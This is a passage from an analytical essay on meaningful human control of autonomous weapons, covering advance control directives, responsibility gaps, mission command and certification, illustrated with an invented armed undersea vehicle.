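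### A directive for the undersea vehicle

Devitt suggests nine items for a directive and leaves the details to each state. The following directive for the armed undersea vehicle follows her list, but the directive and its figures are invented.

1. Description of the system. The vehicle patrols at 4 knots and can stay out for six months. It carries two torpedoes and a passive sonar, which listens without giving out any sound. It can identify a submarine only by its noise.
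2. Operational setting. The area is deep water away from shipping lanes, and friendly submarines will stay out of it until September. Engineers have tested the sonar in similar conditions.
3. Authorised missions. The vehicle may track any submarine. It may attack only a submerged one whose noise matches the enemy class with at least 98% confidence on two separate passes, and only if it detects no surface vessel within 5 kilometres.
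4. Governance and law. The navy's rules of engagement apply, and lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The legal adviser has confirmed that only the enemy operates this class.
5. The commander's goals, risk preferences and values. The commander would rather let ten enemy submarines pass than sink one vessel wrongly. Saving civilian lives comes before secrecy, so the vehicle must relay any distress call it receives.
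6. Lines of responsibility. The manufacturer answers for the navigation and identification software, and the commander for the choice of target, area and firing conditions. The duty officer reads the weekly messages and can recall the vehicle.
7. Safety procedures. The torpedoes stay locked outside the area, during any rescue and whenever the vehicle's position is uncertain by more than 2 kilometres.
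8. Damage and retrieval. If the sonar fails or the hull leaks, the vehicle locks its torpedoes and heads for a recovery point.
9. Records. For every submarine it detects, the vehicle stores the sound, its confidence score, its position and the rule under which it attacked or held fire.

In June, while near the surface for its weekly contact, the vehicle receives a distress call from a sinking fishing boat. Devitt raises a similar case, in which an autonomous vessel is close to stranded civilians. She asks whether it should help if doing so would reveal its position, and stresses that commanders are responsible for inaction as well as action. In our example, the planners had worked through this problem in February, so the vehicle locks its torpedoes and relays the call, and a coastguard ship rescues the crew. The enemy may now know about the patrol, and another officer might think that risk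 too great, but a named commander made the choice with time to think and can explain it.

The neutral navy buys its two submarines in July. One of them crosses the patrol area in August, submerged and far from any ship. Its noise matches the enemy class with 99% confidence on both passes. Every condition for an attack is met, so the vehicle fires.

The directive did include the key fact, confirmed by the legal adviser, that only the enemy operated this class, but nobody was assigned to recheck it. The directive could have listed every fact on which permission to fire depended and required someone to recheck the list before each weekly contact. News of the sale would then have been an obvious reason to recall the vehicle, provided it arrived in time for a contact before the encounter.

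That amendment is easy to think of after the sale. Whoever wrote the directive would also have needed to think of a ceasefire, an enemy crew that defects and an ally that changes its route, and the list has no natural end. A general rule to hold fire in any unplanned situation would not have helped either, because every reading matched a situation they had planned for. Rehearsal has the same weakness, because a simulation contains only what somebody thought to put in it.

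### Australia's system of control

Even a good directive depends on work that other people did years earlier, such as testing the sonar and training the duty officers. Devitt gives Australia's "system of control" as a national example of how this might fit together. The Australian government described the system in a 2019 paper for the UN talks.

Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, explains the idea with a soldier's rifle. Before the soldier fires it, the government has decided to buy it, testers have checked its performance, and lawyers have checked that its performance meets legal standards. The soldier has learned to use it, and commanders have set rules for when to shoot. An autonomous weapon would pass through nine similar stages, from strategic guidance to an evaluation after its use. If these controls were good enough, the weapon could lawfully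 kill with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. Where the weapon cannot adequately assess proportionality, an earlier control could bar it from striking.

Devitt thinks these controls could be used in writing directives. A directive could include test results in its description of the system, and rules of engagement in its section on authorised missions. She also wants commanders involved while engineers are still designing the weapon, so that its interface gives commanders the understanding they will need. She notes that Australia has not committed to directives, and she uses its system of controls only to make her proposal more concrete.

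Lauren Sanders, a legal researcher who served in the Australian Army, considers the system a useful framework to build on, but argues that its strengths can also be weaknesses. It largely describes what a modern military already does, so it is easy to adopt, even without much thought about autonomy. It covers the whole life of a weapon, but people at each stage may then assume that someone else is responsible for legal compliance. A directive might help, because one commander signs it and it lists who is responsible for what. It wouldn't end every dispute, since after the August attack the commander could blame the legal adviser's finding, and the adviser could reply that the finding was true in March.

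Sanders finds that the standards themselves are missing. Australia still has to decide how well a machine must perform, and which legal rules depend so heavily on context that someone must apply them in real time. Testers can count how often a rifle hits its target at a given distance, but with an autonomous weapon they must also judge whether it identifies the right objects and whether it will abort if something else comes too close. Directives don't solve this problem. Nobody has explained why the 98% in the vehicle's directive, though it looks precise, is enough.

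### How well directives have worked in medicine

According to *End-of-life issues in the acute and critically ill patient*, the two most familiar parts of a patient's planning are the living will, which records wishes about treatment, and the durable power of attorney, which appoints someone else to decide. Patients began to use such directives in the 1970s to refuse treatment near death, such as tube feeding. *Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care* reports that the default in most American hospitals was to prolong life unless a document directed otherwise, and that planning gained momentum after a 1990 federal law.

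Decades later, it is still unclear how much good these documents do. In *Advance Directives/Care Planning*, a 2020 editorial, the palliative care physician Morrison cites a count of 80 systematic reviews covering more than 1,660 studies. Together they provide only limited, low-quality evidence that planning changes what happens to patients or their families. Morrison compares directives to his family's 1975 Ford Pinto, a badly designed car whose parts they kept replacing. Reformers added proxies to decide for patients because living wills could not foresee every condition. When patients didn't tell their proxies what they wanted, reformers added programmes to encourage those conversations. They also turned written preferences into medical orders because doctors were ignoring them. None of these changes has consistently given patients more of the care they want.

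Some of his explanations apply only to medicine, such as patients' reluctance to talk about death. But he also argues that choices in hypothetical scenarios are a poor guide to choices in real ones. People adapt to a disability they once dreaded, or want to live long enough to attend a wedding. Commanders' choices may shift in a similar way. An officer who accepts a 2% chance of error in a simulation might not accept it when the sonar has detected a real submarine with a crew aboard.

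*Advance Care Planning, End-of-Life Preferences, and Burdensome Care* (Wolff, Scerpella and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in 51 American primary care practices with 64,915 patients aged 65 or over. Some practices sent patients a blank directive and offered a planning conversation, while the others carried on as usual. Among patients with no preferences on file at the start, 12.0% in the practices that encouraged planning had them on file a year later, compared with 6.6% in the others. The researchers expected planning to reduce burdensome treatment near death, such as mechanical ventilation, but among seriously ill patients who died, 28.8% received such treatment in the practices that encouraged planning and 20.9% in the others.

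The result suggests that an organisation can produce many more documents without achieving their purpose. This is a concern for militaries too, since a navy could easily count signed directives as proof of control. The result doesn't show that directives harm people, because only 4.6% of patients in the planning practices had a planning conversation and the researchers could not tell which treatments individual patients had wanted.

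In another trial, most patients offered planning did have the conversations. Korfage, Carreras and colleagues (2020), in *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer*, followed 1,117 patients at 23 hospitals in six European countries. In the hospitals that offered planning, 90% of the patients took part, in conversations that averaged 93 minutes. Planning made no measurable difference to their quality of life or symptoms. More of them received specialist palliative care than patients in the other hospitals (37% against 27%), and more had a directive in their hospital file, but still only 10% against 3%. Fewer of the patients invited at the planning hospitals agreed to join the trial, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

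Other evidence is more favourable. *Attitudes towards advance care planning amongst community-based older people in England* cites a review of 113 mostly American studies in which planning tended to be associated with less aggressive treatment and fewer hospital stays. This may be partly because people who plan already want less treatment. Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues, in *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, share Morrison's disappointment with the research but reject his conclusion. Morrison and Hickman both later took part in a published discussion, *Caught in a Loop with Advance Care Planning and Advance Directives* (Periyakoil, von Gunten and colleagues, 2022). It starts by admitting that three decades of research have not shown that patients get the care they want, though planning may ease the grief of those who decide for them.

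### Whether a machine would follow its directive better

Devitt cites Morrison and tells militaries to take this evidence seriously, but she replies that "autonomous systems are not human beings and they can be limited". Commanders don't have to plan for the whole of war. They may be able to choose a smaller set of functions for which they can specify acceptable behaviour, and the system will not change its mind or depart from what they authorised.

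An advance control directive avoids some of the failures of medical directives. Margaret Bentley, a Canadian nurse, wrote in 1991 that she did not want a prolonged death from dementia. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* recounts how her husband and daughter understood her wishes but could not persuade doctors, administrators and judges to honour them, and how her carers went on feeding her for five years. The undersea vehicle has no one on board who could overrule the commander. It also carries its directive with it, whereas *A Revised Approach to Advance Personal Planning* points out that a patient's directive may not be at hand when doctors need it.

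Nora Harris's case went wrong for a different reason. *New VSED Advance Directive* describes her 2009 directive, which let her husband refuse tube feeding but did not mention spoon-feeding. When he asked her care home in Oregon to stop spoon-feeding her, it refused, and a court sided with the home because state law required it to help residents eat. More obedient staff would not have filled the gap in the directive. With a weapon, obedience can make such a gap worse. Harris's husband, the staff and a judge all saw that her directive did not clearly cover the situation, and they argued about what to do, but no one is there to notice the problem when the neutral submarine crosses the patrol area.

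Devitt's reply therefore works best for narrow tasks. If the navy confined the vehicle to a strait it had publicly closed to all submarines, the July sale would matter much less, but the weapon would also be less useful. Even on a narrow task, a system can follow its directive and still be wrong about the facts. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the object is actually a set of cardboard wheels the enemy put there as a decoy. She leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy legal and ethical concerns.

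### Deciding for other people, and changing one's mind

Unlike patients, who decide about their own bodies, commanders decide about other people. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders who are in no danger themselves may take the process less seriously. She replies that they risk legal and moral responsibility, as well as moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. These risks are a good reason to expect commanders to be careful, but they do not give commanders authority over a submarine's crew. A patient's directive has authority largely because the patient consented to it, and the crew has not consented to the commander's directive.

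The medical model can show how to make such a decision well, with full information, free choice and repeated discussion. The right to make it has to come from the law of war and the commander's office, as with any other order to attack. This counts against one part of Devitt's proposal, though it doesn't refute her claim, which starts from a weapon that people already consider justified. She wants directives to reflect the commander's own values and appetite for risk, and expects different commanders to set different limits. Medical directives are meant to reflect the patient's own values, but a neutral crew's chance of survival in war should not depend much on which officer planned the patrol. The law gives commanders some room for individual judgment, but its standard of the reasonable commander exists partly to limit such differences.

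The other difference is that a commander who is out of contact with the vehicle can still reconsider an order but cannot revoke it. A patient can revoke a medical directive until it takes effect, which happens when the patient can no longer decide. After that, the patient usually cannot revoke it, but doctors follow it because the patient can no longer make a better-informed decision. The commander ashore can make one, but might learn about the sale on Tuesday, know at once that the order is wrong and have to wait until Monday to cancel it. The navy also chose a vehicle that it could reach only once a week, whereas no patient chooses to lose the ability to decide.

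A patient also usually has somebody at the bedside. The first repair in Morrison's history was the proxy, who could respond when the living will did not fit the case. An officer with a live link to a weapon and the power to cancel its directive would be a reasonable equivalent, but the vehicle has no such link between contacts. The navy could have the torpedoes lock themselves unless an officer renewed the permission at each weekly contact. Someone would then have to make a decision every week instead of just reading a message. After five months of identical messages, though, officers could easily start renewing the permission without checking.

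## The view that control does not require attention at the moment of attack

Officers who renew a weapon's permission every week without checking anything are not really paying attention. Some philosophers and military writers think control should not be tied to attention at all. They see control as a lasting relation between people and a weapon, which depends on what people understood when they built the weapon, set its limits and sent it out, and on whether it then does what they had reason to want. Watching the weapon may help maintain that relation, but a weapon can be under control while nobody watches it.

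In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) make the philosophical case for this view. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, as Schwarz does, but reach a more hopeful conclusion. On that theory, people control an action when the process leading to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going out to help someone in the street fails the first condition, because the process behind his behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second condition, because those reasons are somebody else's.

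Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to processes that run partly through machines, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

Tracking requires the system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect. The system must respond both to facts, such as whether children are near a target, and to what people would want done about those facts.

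They explain this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you leave a Wimbledon final to make coffee, come back to see Federer serving for the match, and switch off, sure that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win this year's match, so your belief is true, but you would have believed it even if he had lost. A weapon can be right by luck in the same way. Testing tracking means asking what the weapon would have done if the facts or people's reasons had been different. A perfect record of attacks can't show this. The program that told wolves from dogs by the snow also did well until somebody showed it a dog in the snow.

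The reasons can belong to designers, commanders or lawmakers as well as the operator, and they don't have to be good. If a commander knowingly carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under control and the commander as culpable.

Tracing is about people. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both parts of this test:

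- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects, given their role.

To meet the test, the same person must both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Even though everyone meant well, the weapon is not under meaningful human control, because nobody meets both parts of the test.

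### Applying the conditions to the frigate and the patrol

On this account, someone could control the frigate's system even though it fires within three seconds. The captain wants it to shoot down missiles and spare friendly aircraft. It may do the first very well. But if one of the four objects were a friendly jet returning low and fast, the system would still fire, because the jet looks like a missile on radar. The system therefore fails to track one of the captain's most important reasons, even on days when there is no jet and every interception is correct.

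The navy can improve tracking without changing the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a self-driving car that handles cyclists badly could stay under control if it had its own lane. The return corridor for aircraft, which the captain might think of during one of Devitt's rehearsals, would similarly give people more control over the system, even though the officer at the console would still have no time to think.

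Whether the frigate's system meets the tracing condition depends on who knows about the jets. If only the engineers do, and they leave the matter to the captain, this is the split between programmers and commanders described above. Training the captain would close it. The Delft philosophers also think users have a duty to find out beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, so designers have a duty to make this easy to check.

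The undersea vehicle is harder to judge. It responds to the noise of one class of submarine. In March this matched the commander's reason for attacking, since only the enemy had that class. But the vehicle would have attacked a neutral submarine of the same class, in March as well as in August. On a strict reading, it never tracked the commander's reasons, and nothing happened for five months to reveal this. On a more lenient reading, a neutral submarine of that class was too remote a possibility in March to count, and tracking failed only with the sale in July. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow either reading, because they say that people must set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. That threshold should presumably depend on the length of the mission, since something too unlikely to matter much over an afternoon may well happen within five months.

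The facts can change, and so can people's reasons. After July, the navy would want to spare the neutral submarines, but until the next contact the vehicle can act only on what people wanted at the last one.

Tracing might still succeed, because the officer who approved the orders in March may have understood the sonar and accepted that she would answer for its mistakes. The navy would then know whom to question, even though the weapon no longer did what anybody wanted. But the Delft philosophers say the purpose of tracing is to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, not merely to help find someone to blame. Tracing does not serve that purpose if the officer reading the messages in August, the fourth in the job, has never heard that the orders depended on who owned that class of submarine.

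This account partly supports Asaro and Sharkey. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with them that the robots of 2018 could not track the reasoning that the law of war requires, and that a robot attacking without supervision in an unstructured environment would be out of control. The two sides disagreed only about whether this must always be so.

### Setting limits before launch

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology argues that people can already control weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. Wood regards the demand for direct human control over every attack as an undeclared ban on such weapons, which would also forbid many accepted anti-missile defences. Soldiers who lay anti-tank mines or fire long-range artillery can't steer the weapon afterwards either, but they control it beforehand by limiting what it can do.

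Some limits are physical. A weapon carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits depend on where and when people use the weapon. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon whose radar, sound and ground-vibration sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it at night, when they expect enemy tanks to be out and farmers to be at home.

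Users can then set rules for choosing targets. They might require all the sensors to agree, add a camera where there are many kinds of vehicle, or load a list of markings that identify vehicles the weapon must never attack. In soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, they might switch off the vibration sensor because the weapon might otherwise find no targets. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set such rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Wood thinks meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

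Some of these limits are less secure than others because they depend on what other people do. The five-mile range protects the distant city whatever goes wrong with the software, but farmers are safe under the night-time rule only if they stay at home, and some of them harvest after dark. The undersea vehicle's orders had both kinds of limit. It could not leave its area, but the rule about which submarines to attack depended on other navies not buying the same class.

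### Extending a person's will or offloading it

Wood uses these ideas to distinguish will-extending systems, through which people carry out their own decisions, from will-offloading systems, to which people in effect hand over their decisions.

Wood's example of a will-extending system is a weapon that a soldier sends to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square. Each hit carries out a choice the soldier has made. If the soldier knows the weapon might mistake a bulldozer for a tank, takes precautions and sends it anyway, Wood thinks the weapon is still under meaningful control even if it hits a bulldozer. He compares the soldier to one who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing civilians might be inside.

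Wood's main example on the other side is an AI program that recommends targets to an analyst but cannot attack anything itself. Because the program has processed far more information, the analyst may come to trust its recommendations over their own judgment and approve whatever it suggests. A person then takes the last step in every attack without making a real decision. Wood doesn't think all such programs have this effect, and he accepts that design and training make a large difference.

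If he is right, a person's presence at the moment of attack does not reliably show who is in control. The analyst decides very little despite being in the loop, whereas the soldier has decided a great deal without being in it. Sharkey distrusts human approval for a similar reason, though Sharkey would hardly accept the soldier's weapon as the alternative.

The trouble with the distinction is that it depends more on how people behave than on which system they use. If the soldier's planning software had proposed the grid square, the hour and the sensor settings, and he had clicked "accept", he would have offloaded his will before the will-extending weapon was launched. Wood says that people who deploy these weapons must consider the whole context in advance. That describes a conscientious user, and he assumes throughout that states and their forces act in good faith. He also calls his treatment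 of the distinction a brief first look.

Wood thinks the tracking condition requires too much of machines. He imagines setting his office thermostat and forgetting that a colleague is coming whose medical condition means they may fall ill if the room is cold. The thermostat can't respond to this moral reason to keep the room warm, but he says he still controls it and the failure is his own. In a more extreme example, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun but uses it with gross negligence.

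The two accounts are closer than this makes them sound, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count a weapon as controlled if its commander knows that it can't follow the law and uses it anyway. The disagreement is about reasons that the user has overlooked or could not know. After the July sale, Wood would presumably say that the navy still controlled the vehicle but was wrong about the facts, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that the navy had lost control. Their description seems more useful for preventing the attack, because it makes the sale a fault in the system that somebody needs to fix.

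The man firing into the air is also an awkward example for Wood. Elsewhere Wood says that a weapon is under meaningful control if its user is competent and can reasonably foresee what it will do. The man can't foresee where his bullets will land. If he still has meaningful control, the word "meaningful" rules out very little.

For long missions, Wood is stricter than his main argument suggests. He writes that distance in time does not in itself undermine control, but that precautions must grow with it. In footnotes he adds that responsible use requires narrow limits on time and area, and he excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. He doesn't say how narrow the limits must be, but five months seems too long.

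### Control through rules and across a weapon's life

Heather Roff, who wrote the 2016 briefing paper with Richard Moyes, later complained that people had misread "meaningful human control". In *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, she argues that the term always meant processes and rules that people create and govern before, during and after a war, not physical control of the weapon. She says nobody has ever had physical control of a weapon after release, from slings to nuclear missiles. She thinks it illogical to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate autonomous weapon just because a person fired the mortar.

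Roff draws on two terms from American military doctrine. Positive control is assurance that forces will carry out authorised orders, and negative control is the prevention of unauthorised use. For the undersea vehicle, the recall order was a form of positive control, and the torpedo locks were a form of negative control. Neither required anyone to watch the patrol, although the recall order could work only when the vehicle was in contact.

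Roff acknowledges that much depends on which authority a commander may delegate, but she leaves that question aside. Asaro cares most about that question, so she doesn't answer him.

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law, looks for human control across a weapon's whole life. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, she describes an imaginary drone that spots enemy fighters in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. It requests permission to attack, but with one second left it fires while the operator is still deliberating, killing six civilians. The public then asks whether the operator had control. Trabucco thinks people should also ask about the developers and the planner who let the drone strike in remote areas.

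She divides the weapon's life into design and development, operational planning, and the tactical stage that ends in an attack. Developers set limits on the system's behaviour. Planners decide whether to use it in a particular place. She thinks this decision gets too little attention, since a city and an empty desert pose very different risks. Earlier choices still affect the operator at the tactical stage. A screen showing a 95% chance that the target is an enemy may lead to a different decision from one showing a 5% chance that it is not.

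Trabucco doubts that supervision alone is enough, whether a system acts too fast or sits idle for too long. But she does not claim that the decisions at all these stages add up to meaningful control. She is right to be cautious, because on the frigate, the engineers, the planners and the captain could each make a sensible decision while believing that someone else had dealt with returning aircraft. Sanders had the same worry about Australia's system of control.

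She also argues that holding people accountable after an attack isn't a form of control, because it has no effect on how the weapon performs. Tracing avoids this objection only if it changes what people do before the attack. For example, an engineer who expects to be held accountable for a missile-defence system may test whether it would fire on friendly jets.

### Command through intent

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the language of control with that of command. Devitt uses the same phrase but relies on detailed directives, while they build on mission command, in which a commander gives the aim and subordinates choose the method.

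Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and argue that this sacrifices speed and exposes communication links to enemy jamming. Santoni de Sio, van den Hoven, Wood and Roff would all reject that definition, so the dispute is partly about terms. The more important disagreement is over how much the machine may work out for itself. Hepworth and colleagues would let it break a mission into parts and delegate those parts to other machines.

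Their example is an invented uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and he chooses a partly hidden track. He tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. When it raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2–3%, within its limits. Then it finds a fallen tree, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. Its message to the commander fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. He learns of this partway through and approves.

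The table compares Hepworth and colleagues' judgment of whether machines can meet six principles of mission command with an earlier assessment by Robert Bunker.

| Principle | Bunker (2020) | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in the form of confidence that the machine will function |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
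| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, but only within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

They think mutual trust is the one principle machines cannot meet at all, because the commander can have confidence in the vehicle but the vehicle can't trust him back. They also think machines fall short of people in two other ways. A machine can have a working model of the mission and its limits, but not a person's subjective understanding. It can also take disciplined initiative, acting independently in pursuit of the commander's aim, but only within set bounds.

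Their case for raising Bunker's ratings rests largely on the evacuation, along with recent advances in AI. The evacuation is hypothetical, so it illustrates what they have in mind but doesn't show that a machine could do it. They concede that researchers have not yet defined, let alone measured, a machine's understanding of a mission.

The reasoning behind the ground vehicle's detour is more troubling when the machine is a weapon. Suppose the undersea vehicle may fire only at a 98% match, and it detects a submarine at 97% but cannot ask for advice. Its commander plainly intends to sink enemy submarines, so a good subordinate might conclude by the same reasoning that the commander would want the shot. But for Devitt and Wood, the 98% limit is a large part of what gives people control. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to stay within certified bounds, so they could reply that some limits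 are firm and others flexible. A weapon's commander would then need to know beforehand which limits are firm.

They also argue that a chain of responsibility always exists because people decide to deploy these systems. They hold the military unit as a whole accountable. This standard is looser than tracing, because a unit could be accountable even if no one in it both understood the weapon and expected to answer for it.

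### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the computer scientist Andreas Matthias argues against the claim that somebody is always responsible. He begins with ordinary machines. We hold the operator responsible if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer if it has a fault. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

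Matthias then imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from experience what ground is easy to cross. It too falls into a hole, although the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the mistake came from what the vehicle learned on Mars. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make errors, so the mistake may not even be a defect. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it. He thinks society must either accept such gaps or stop using these machines, and he considers stopping unrealistic.

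Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He asks whether we should blame the designers, the officer who ordered the weapon's use or the machine itself when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime for a person. He argues that we can't fairly blame the designers, because they built the weapon to act on its own, and that we can't punish a machine. Blaming the officer, he says, would sometimes mean blaming them for "actions over which they had no control". Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because somebody must be answerable for killing in war.

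One reply is to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but we blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. An officer who releases an unpredictable weapon has likewise chosen to rely on it. If this is right, Sparrow looks for control at the wrong time, because the officer had it when deciding whether to use the weapon.

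This works only if the officer could have foreseen the harm. We would not blame the driver if somebody had secretly drugged his tea. Matthias would say that learning machines are often like the drugged tea, since even their makers can't predict what they will do. A military can partly avoid this problem by forbidding a weapon to learn during its mission, as Wood recommends. That removes the feature the Mars example depends on, but some unpredictability remains. As Matthias points out, people can test a neural network's behaviour but can't look inside it to see what it has failed to learn.

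In the undersea vehicle case, the software did what its makers expected, but circumstances changed. The commander could not have foreseen that a particular navy would buy two submarines in July, but she could easily have foreseen that something relevant might change within five months. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit either, and we blame him because he knew the kind of risk he was taking. By that standard, she is responsible for sending out a weapon with no good way of detecting that its orders were out of date.

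The commander can be responsible for taking that risk without being guilty of a war crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that criminal law requires intent or knowledge for war crimes. The commander neither wanted to sink a neutral submarine nor knew that she would. Tracing may justify blaming or dismissing her without giving a court enough grounds to convict her.

If she had taken every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. That wouldn't prove that the machine had created a new gap in responsibility, because the captain of a crewed submarine, out of contact and hearing the same noise, might have made the same mistake without being to blame. The machine makes matters worse when it replaces a person who would have noticed something wrong, or when people rely on it in places where they would never have sent a crew with so little information.

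### Moral crumple zones

A military can also hide a gap in responsibility by blaming somebody who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them with little practice for such a moment.

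Devitt uses the term for one of the dangers that operators face in her "cooked apple" position, along with detachment and moral injury. The frigate officer is an obvious candidate. She had a button and did not press it, so an inquiry could blame her for the pilot's death and leave the system in service. The operator in Trabucco's story, who was still thinking when the drone fired, is another.

Devitt's remedy, a directive that makes the planning commander answerable, is fairer if the commander had time, knowledge and a choice. But a commander who signs without understanding the weapon can become a crumple zone too, much like the officer with the button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that battlespace, whether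 staff could switch it off at once and whether an enemy could take over its software. They warn that commanders will not be able to judge all this just because official procedures require it.

The tracing condition guards against this by requiring understanding, but the Delft philosophers' definition doesn't explicitly require authority. An engineer would meet both parts of the test if he knew that the frigate's system can't recognise friendly jets and expected people to blame him if it shot one down, even if he had no power to keep it off the ship. Since the philosophers want somebody who can take active steps to prevent harm, they would probably agree that this person must also be able to change the weapon's limits or refuse to let it be deployed.

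## The view that testing and certifying weapons matters more than human supervision

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots, thinks human judgment does more good in deciding whether to allow a weapon on a ship than in supervising it from a console. Whoever makes that decision needs to know how the weapon behaves, and most of that knowledge comes from tests. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for Technology and Society magazine, she called meaningful human control "illusory" and urged governments to demand "meaningful human certification" instead.

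Cummings begins with people who choose targets in a hurry. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar plane had let the helicopters into the zone, but a different controller was talking to the F-15 pilots. One investigation found 130 human errors. The pilots had full control over their missiles, but Cummings doubts that people under that much pressure are exercising meaningful control. She doesn't conclude that a machine should have made the decision to fire, because she thinks people still identify moving targets better than machines do.

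When the target is fixed, such as a building, analysts, lawyers and senior officials may spend weeks planning the attack, which leaves the pilot little to judge on arrival. The pilot is also busy flying the plane and watching for missiles. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly more than 1,000 miles and strike to within about a metre, and Cummings thinks it already carries out the strike better than a pilot.

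### What Cummings would certify, and who would sign

Cummings wants people to certify both the target and the weapon's design. A senior decision-maker certifies that the target is lawful and states the conditions under which it remains so. For the design to be certified, tests must show that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than people would in similar circumstances, copes with unexpected events, keeps to the rules of engagement and resists hacking. She thinks militaries would be obliged to use a weapon that could pass these tests even for moving targets.

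Cummings would require both the manufacturer and the military service buying the weapon to certify it to international standards that nobody has written yet. Both want the weapon in service, so a lot depends on those standards. Cummings would also end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents, which would give them a reason to be careful about what they certify.

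Her other example shows why certifying the weapon alone isn't enough. In May 1999, an American satellite-guided bomb meant for a Yugoslav supply warehouse hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The bomb went to its programmed coordinates, but they were wrong, and the review had missed the mistake. No test of the bomb would have prevented this. The same is true of the undersea vehicle's sonar, which correctly identifies the class of submarine in August.

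### Heller's case against relying on people in combat

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, makes a fuller argument for certification in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He thinks critics of these weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he means to do. Real soldiers fall short of this in several ways, which he sorts into classes:

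- Cognitive bias. People in a hurry rely on intuition. Military cadets who had just seen pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun. Before a 2021 drone strike in Afghanistan, the military expected a suicide attack from a certain make of car, ignored signs that the car it was watching was harmless, and killed ten civilians.
- Physiology. In an army simulation of combat with 2,000 soldiers, a quarter could not hit 23 targets out of 40, the minimum needed to qualify. In another study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as fighters.
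- Situation. Noise and time pressure make people work faster and make more mistakes. Heat makes them worse at reading maps.
- Emotion. Simulated combat impaired the thinking of Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than drunkenness does. In an experiment with police officers, those in a state of high anxiety made the wrong choice almost 20% of the time when deciding whether to shoot.
- Social bias. Close-knit groups under threat tend to agree too readily, especially under a forceful leader.

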